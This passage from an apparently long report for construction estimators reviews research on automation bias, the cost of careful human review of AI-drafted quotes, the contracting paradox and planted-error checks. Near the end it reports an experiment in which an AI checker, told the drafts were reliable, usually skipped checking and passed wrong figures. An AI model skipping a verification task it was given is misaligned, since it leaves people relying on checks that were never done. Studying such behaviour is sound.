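| AI tool | 37% | 60% | 50% | 49% |
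| "AI employee" | 30% | 56% | 72% | 49% |

The totals are the same, but the company needs 44 percent more second reviews. The assumption is also optimistic, since Panko's groups showed that people tend to miss the same errors. If the label makes the second reviewer less careful too, and they find only 30 percent of the remaining errors, the "AI employee" total falls to 45 percent. In a two-person contracting firm there may be nobody to pass the budget to, so the errors that the first reviewer misses go to the client.

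### Teachers correcting unfair marks

A larger experiment did find over-trust, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which the teachers then revised. The researchers varied whether the mark appeared to come from a person or an AI, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part, all working in Greece. In one exercise it describes, four of the five parts were correct, so the work was worth eight points, but the mark was five. The screen showed everything the teacher needed to spot the error.

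Goulas and colleagues measured how far a teacher's revised mark still was from a fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the gap for harsh marks was 22 percent larger when the original mark was labelled as coming from an AI. For lenient marks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

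The 22 percent describes how much larger the gap between the revised and correct marks was, not how many more teachers accepted the AI's mark. If the correct mark is eight and teachers who believe a colleague gave the five raise it to seven on average, the gap is one point. With the AI label, the gap would be 1.22 points and the average revised mark 6.78. The student would lose about a fifth of a point because of the label and a whole point because teachers correct marks too timidly, whoever gave them.

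A general trust in machines does not easily explain the difference between harsh and lenient marks, because it should lead people to accept both kinds of error. Perhaps teachers expect a computer to be strict, so they find a low mark from one plausible. If so, over-trust depends on what people think the software is good at. An estimator who considers takeoff software thorough might accept a quantity that is too high but question one that is too low. This is a guess that the grading experiment did not test.

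The main point of *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) is that distrusting AI in principle did not stop teachers from accepting its grading mistakes. In the emissions experiment, however, people who were skeptical of AI accepted fewer of its errors.

### Physicians with wrong drafts and wrong advice

Two studies of physicians show how much a comparison group matters. In the first, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The physicians could edit each draft before sending it.

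According to the summary on epocrates, 35 to 45 percent of the 20 physicians sent a given faulty draft unedited, and 13 to 15 failed to deal with the error adequately. This means at least four physicians edited a typical faulty draft without adequately dealing with its error. A record of edits is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer checked the draft. For example, an estimator who rewords the covering paragraph of a quote may not have checked any of the quantities.

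Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe, so they were more confident than their results justified. But no physicians in the study replied without a draft or reviewed the same errors in a colleague's draft, so the study doesn't show whether they missed errors because they trusted the drafts too much, because they hurried, or because any physician would have overlooked them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, and planted no errors for the other half. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI answers critically.

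Physicians given the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both saw sound advice, the difference on the other three averaged 28 points.

The comparison physicians in this trial had correct AI advice rather than none, so the trial does not measure over-trust in the most direct way. For example, if a physician would score 78 percent alone, 85 with correct advice and 57 with wrong advice, the trial would show a loss of 28 points, but only 21 of those would be harm from the wrong advice. The other 7 would be help that the physician did not get. A third group with no AI would have separated the two. The direction of the result is still convincing, because a loss of 28 points would be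 a lot to attribute to missing help alone.

Neither study shows whether the physicians deferred to AI in particular. Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say*, an experiment with more than 250 physicians who read chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as the work of an AI. The physicians diagnosed less accurately when the advice was wrong, regardless of the label. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice still misled them.

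This suggests that much of the harm comes from seeing a wrong answer, regardless of its source. Once a physician has read a plausible diagnosis, or an estimator has read a plausible wall area, it becomes the starting point for their own judgment.

### Rejecting good advice

People may also rely on algorithms too little after seeing them make mistakes, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes in summarizing this research. The best-known evidence comes from the forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They also lost confidence in the model more readily than in a person after seeing mistakes.

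Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave such advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

In a more realistic setting, Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment.

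A low rate of use does not by itself prove under-trust. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed how 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4 percent of the drafts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered, and the rate of use rose from 12 to 20 percent as the hospital system improved its prompts. The professionals may have been right to ignore many of the drafts. To show under-trust, researchers have to know which drafts were good, as they did in the emissions experiment, where 79 percent of workers rejected a correct value.

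For a contractor, rejecting good figures can cancel out the benefit of catching bad ones. Suppose a takeoff has 100 lines, of which five are wrong. The estimator corrects three of those but also changes ten correct quantities, and five of the replacements are wrong. After the review, the takeoff has seven errors instead of five.

### What this means for estimators

The experiments give little evidence that people are generally less critical of a document because AI wrote it. The label had no average effect on the managers or on the physicians reading X-rays, and a limited effect on the teachers. There is stronger evidence that wrong advice misleads people, so an estimator is probably at risk from any draft with a plausible wrong number, including one by a trainee. AI still makes the problem bigger, because it lets a firm produce many more drafts and turns people who used to measure into reviewers.

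None of these experiments tested estimators, and the studies of AI takeoffs described earlier provide only weak evidence. The first-time user who changed manual quantities to match Togal.AI's may have trusted the software too much, but one inexperienced person's behavior, with no comparison group, isn't enough to establish that. Estimators told Chau and colleagues that they repeat AI takeoffs by hand, which is reasonable given the error rates in Handoff's test and so isn't a clear sign that they trust the software too little.

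Unlike the physicians, an estimator who doubts a quantity can measure it. This helps only if they measure before accepting the software's figure. The teachers also had all the information they needed, and many still left the mark too low.

Unit prices and labor hours are harder to check. An estimator judging whether $22 per square foot is reasonable for a framed wall is in much the same position as a physician weighing a suggested diagnosis, so the physicians' results probably apply best here. The size of the effect may differ, because an estimator usually has past jobs to compare with and more time to price an extension than the 20 minutes that Wiles's managers had for five documents.

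Lines missing from a draft may be a greater danger. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it were much more likely to miss the event than those without it, because the aid had changed where they looked. An estimator who works through a finished takeoff instead of the drawings could miss the extension's insulation in the same way.

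Over-trust is also likely to grow as the software improves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied over-trust in another flight simulation, in which people did two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. People were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They noticed most of the failures when monitoring the engines was their only job. An estimator who reviews takeoffs between phone calls and site visits, using software that is nearly always right, works in conditions close to those in which people missed the most failures. None of the recent studies covers months of daily use, which is how long an estimator would need to form a habit of trusting the software too much.

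A less careful reviewer with better software can still send out better documents. Suppose today's software produces a takeoff with 20 wrong lines in 100, and a wary estimator catches 75 percent of them, which leaves five. A later version produces two wrong lines in 100, and the same estimator, now used to finding nothing, catches 30 percent of the errors, which leaves 1.4 on average. The client is better off, but the estimator is in a weaker position if one of those lines leads to a claim, because a careful colleague would have been more likely to find it.

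## What careful review costs and how to get it

The number of errors that reach the client depends on the software and the reviewer together:

errors left = line items × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose software drafts a quote with 120 line items, 5 percent of them wrong, and the estimator catches half of the errors. Three errors remain (120 × 0.05 × 0.5). If a better program gets only 2 percent of the lines wrong, but the estimator is now used to clean drafts and catches only a fifth of the errors, about 1.9 remain (120 × 0.02 × 0.8). If the estimator had stayed as careful as before, 1.2 would remain.

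The client is better off with the new program even if the estimator stops checking altogether, because only 2.4 errors would remain, fewer than with the old program. A smaller improvement could have left the client worse off. If the new program got 4 percent of the lines wrong and the estimator caught a fifth of the errors, 3.8 would remain, more than with the old program.

### When careful review pays for itself

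Say the estimator's time costs $60 an hour. A careful review takes two hours and catches half the errors, while a quick one takes half an hour and catches a fifth. Each remaining error costs the firm $300 on average.

| Lines wrong in the draft | Review | Errors left | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Careful | 3.0 | $900 | $120 | $1,020 |
| 5% | Quick | 4.8 | $1,440 | $30 | $1,470 |
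| 2% | Careful | 1.2 | $360 | $120 | $480 |
| 2% | Quick | 1.9 | $576 | $30 | $606 |

Careful review saves $450 overall with the old program but only $126 with the new one. It takes an extra 90 minutes, which cost $90, and the reviewer catches 1.8 more errors with the old program but only 0.72 more with the new one. Careful review therefore saves money if the average error costs more than $50 with the old program or $125 with the new one.

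*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much less a reviewer should check as software improves, using a model in which a draft contains at most one serious error. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, the best policy always lets through errors in 0.85 percent of drafts, so better software saves time but doesn't make the finished documents more accurate. The reviewer should catch 83 percent of the errors if 5 percent of drafts contain one, but only 58 percent if 2 percent do.

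Overestimating the reliability of a program that is often wrong wastes more time than underestimating it. With the same figures, a reviewer who thinks such a program is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors. One who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below the threshold, a firm would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A small contractor might take years to issue that many quotes.

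### Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox

An owner who reviews their own quotes pays for the errors they miss, so they have a reason to spend the extra 90 minutes. A firm has to give its employees a reason to do the same. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating employees to review carefully becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the school's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

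In the general version, the firm first announces how it will pay. The reviewer, who knows the pay rule and how often the AI is wrong, then decides how much effort to make. More effort makes catching an error more likely, but the reviewer would rather make less. The firm can't see the effort and can base pay only on whether the finished work is correct.

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one quote in ten, and the firm pays a bonus for every quote that turns out to have none. After a quick review, 92 percent of quotes are free of serious errors. After a careful one, 95 percent are. The extra 90 minutes raise the estimator's chance of a bonus by only three percentage points, so the bonus must be at least:

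$90 ÷ 0.03 = $3,000 per quote

If the AI improves until only one quote in 100 has a serious error, careful review raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.3 percentage points, and the bonus has to be $30,000. The firm would pay it on almost every quote, usually because the AI's draft was already right.

The review itself may be well worth doing. If a serious error costs the firm $10,000 and occurs in one draft in ten, careful review saves $300 per quote and takes $90 of the estimator's time. But no firm would pay a $3,000 bonus to save $300. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may instead limit its use of AI, rely on AI and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

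More complicated bonus schemes don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues show that if the firm pays a fixed amount for each correct output, expected pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, although their proven minimum rises much more slowly. Random spot checks don't help, because a quote picked at random will probably be correct even if nobody reviewed it.

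The result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that pay can't be negative. A $3,000 fine for each serious error missed would give the estimator the same incentive as the $3,000 bonus, but a careful estimator would pay it on only 5 percent of quotes. Few employees would accept such terms, and employment law often restricts them. Another assumption is that the firm can't observe effort, although software logs may record how long a review took. The reviewer in the model cares only about pay and effort, whereas an engineer may also care about their license and reputation.

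There is little direct evidence that employees behave this way. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications. Recruiters given high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those given low-quality AI or none. This result fits the model, but over-trust would also explain it. The small bonus in the emissions experiment had no meaningful effect, which also fits the model but is weak evidence for it.

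The paradox is less severe when people can predict where the AI will fail. If one quote in 100 has a serious error, but all the errors occur in the tenth of quotes that involve sloping roofs, then one in ten of those quotes is wrong. The estimator can review the sloping-roof quotes carefully and spend less time on the rest.

### Paying estimators by the quote

A firm that pays estimators for each quote they issue doesn't reward accuracy. Suppose it pays $150 per quote, and each quote takes two hours of work besides the review. In a 40-hour week, a careful estimator using the better program issues ten quotes, earns $1,500 and leaves 12 errors, while a quick one issues 16, earns $2,400 and leaves about 31.

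In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited time between doing each project well and completing more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, better AI improves total performance. If the worker overrates it, they may reduce their effort so much that, over some range of AI capability, better AI leads to worse results. The worker in the model cares whether each project succeeds, but an estimator paid per quote has no financial reason to.

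Paying by the hour would remove the $900 reward for hurrying, but it wouldn't reward care. Qi and Wang also suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the AI. A small firm could do this cheaply by recording the errors it finds in each draft and showing estimators the totals. Their other suggestion is to charge workers part of the cost of using the AI, but this would have little effect when a draft costs a few cents.

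### Estimating before seeing the AI's figure

An estimator who works out the wall area before opening the draft has their own figure to compare with the software's. The best-known evidence for this approach is an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). It tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. In one design, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. The designs also gave the most help to people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the estimators who most need help might benefit least.

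Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't help much if the person has no confidence in their own. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered reasoning problems before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 percent. If someone would otherwise switch 60 percent of the time, one more point would reduce that to about 47 percent. The analysis was exploratory. It controlled for who was right, so confidence made people resist good advice as well as bad.

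Neither study involved estimators or building quantities. Doing the whole takeoff first would also use up the time the software is supposed to save. Estimating only the most expensive lines would be cheaper. In the house extension quote, the framed walls, roof framing and footings make up 49 percent of the price before markup. Measuring those three at five minutes each would cost $15, though it wouldn't reveal the missing insulation.

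### Links from each quantity to the drawing

Some software can link each quantity to the place on the drawing where it found it. This makes review faster, which also weakens the contracting paradox. If the links cut the extra time for a careful review from 90 minutes to 45 without lowering the detection rate, the $3,000 bonus falls to $1,500. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier.

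The evidence is mixed and comes from text tasks. In *HoT* (2025), people checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions about 15 seconds faster when the software highlighted the facts each answer relied on. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people think it was right. Similarly, a link to the correct wall on a plan could reassure an estimator who doesn't notice that the software failed to deduct the door.

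*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked individual claims in AI answers to evidence in research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they edited its text about as much. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated interface kept them from using the links properly. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated source passages that supported an AI's answers and found long ones hard to use without highlighting. The study collected ratings, so it doesn't show whether the passages helped anyone find an error.

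No published experiment appears to have tested clickable links between quantities and construction drawings. To use them, a small firm would mainly have to choose software that has them and spend time opening them. Links can't reveal a missing line, because there is nothing to click on. For catching omissions, a plan on which the software shades everything it has measured may be more useful, since an unmeasured room would stay white.

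### Planted errors in routine work

Planted errors can measure a reviewer's detection rate, and they may also raise it. Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus only when a reviewer catches a planted error. Suppose the firm plants a serious error in one quote in ten. For the extra 90 minutes of review to be worthwhile, the bonus must satisfy:

0.1 × 0.3 × bonus ≥ $90, so the bonus must be at least $3,000

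The 0.3 is the difference in detection rate between careful and quick review. Because a careful estimator earns the bonus on only 5 percent of quotes, the average cost is $150 per quote. When the AI makes a serious error in one quote in 100, the ordinary accuracy bonus costs almost $30,000 per quote. The planted-error bonus doesn't have to rise as the AI improves, because the firm decides how many errors to plant. Yin and colleagues support the scheme with proofs and simulations, but they haven't tested it on people.

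Experiments on visual search suggest that planted errors can help even without a bonus. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. Many airports counter this by projecting fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

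In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, all or half of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. A firm that plants only mistyped quantities in drafts may therefore do little to help its estimators notice missing insulation.

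Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI has made before, which a firm can collect as it corrects drafts. Planting and recording one might take a colleague ten minutes, or $10 worth of time. Someone must also remove every planted error before the quote goes out, or the firm may be bound by a quote that contains one. A contractor who works alone can't plant errors without knowing where they are, and would need an outside bookkeeper or a program to do it.

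### A second independent takeoff

Chen and Howe compared having a second person read each image with adding planted targets for a single reader to find. In the breast-screening procedure they studied, two radiologists read each scan independently and a third settles any disagreement. In the alternative, one person searched each image, but enough planted targets were added to raise the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. Two small laboratory experiments, each with seven pairs of initial searchers, gave no convincing evidence that the planted targets made people better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

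A second reader is only a partial solution. Earlier research found that when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. If two estimators each catch half of the errors independently, a quarter of the errors remain. But if the second catches only 30 percent of what the first missed, 35 percent remain.

An AI can be one of the two readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection held steady with half as many independent human readings, but disagreements that needed settling rose by 38 percent. In the paper's own data, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than if it came from a person. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent for a human first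 reader, because the AI raised too many false alarms.

The same arrangement might work for takeoffs, since Handoff's estimators and software tended to make different errors, but it is expensive and hasn't been tested on them. A six-hour manual takeoff would cost $360. If it caught half of the 1.2 errors left after careful review, it would be worthwhile only if the average error cost more than $600. A small firm could reserve it for its largest fixed-price jobs.

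### A second AI as checker

Having another AI check the draft is much cheaper. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. GPT-5.5, the best of the systems tested, caught 71 of the errors at about four cents each, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found no additional errors, so a contractor would do better to use a checker from a different developer than to run the same one twice.

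Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. This is a serious weakness for construction, where missing items were the estimators' most common error in Handoff's test.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, far more than anyone would want to investigate for a small quote. *To Err Is Human* (2025), an earlier study of published AI research, reports that people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes its checker flagged in 60 papers, or 83 percent. That left less than one false alarm per paper. In a separate test, the checker found 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes.

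Results also vary greatly by system and type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found about 91 percent of planted numerical errors, in one case by writing and running small programs to check the numbers. The weakest found fewer than 5 percent of all errors. These tests used research papers, so they are weak evidence of whether a second AI would notice a mismeasured roof. It would have to read the drawings, which general models still did poorly in Handoff's test.

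An AI checker may also skip checks if it is told that the draft is reliable. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30 percent of a set of short financial briefs and had one AI model check them against company filings. When told the true error rate, the model let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3 percent, it usually checked nothing and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs. A warning to treat the claimed rate as unverified didn't help. The instructions gave explicit costs for checking and for missed errors, and the model's decisions mostly followed from those costs and the stated error rate. A contractor should therefore leave the supplier's accuracy claims out of the instructions and tell the checker to examine every line.

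Computing will probably cost well under a dollar per quote, so most of the expense is the time spent investigating what the checker flags. But a good checker makes careful human review more expensive to reward. If it removes 60 percent of the serious errors before the estimator sees the draft, they fall from one quote in 100 to one in 250, and the accuracy bonus needed for careful review rises from $30,000 to $75,000.
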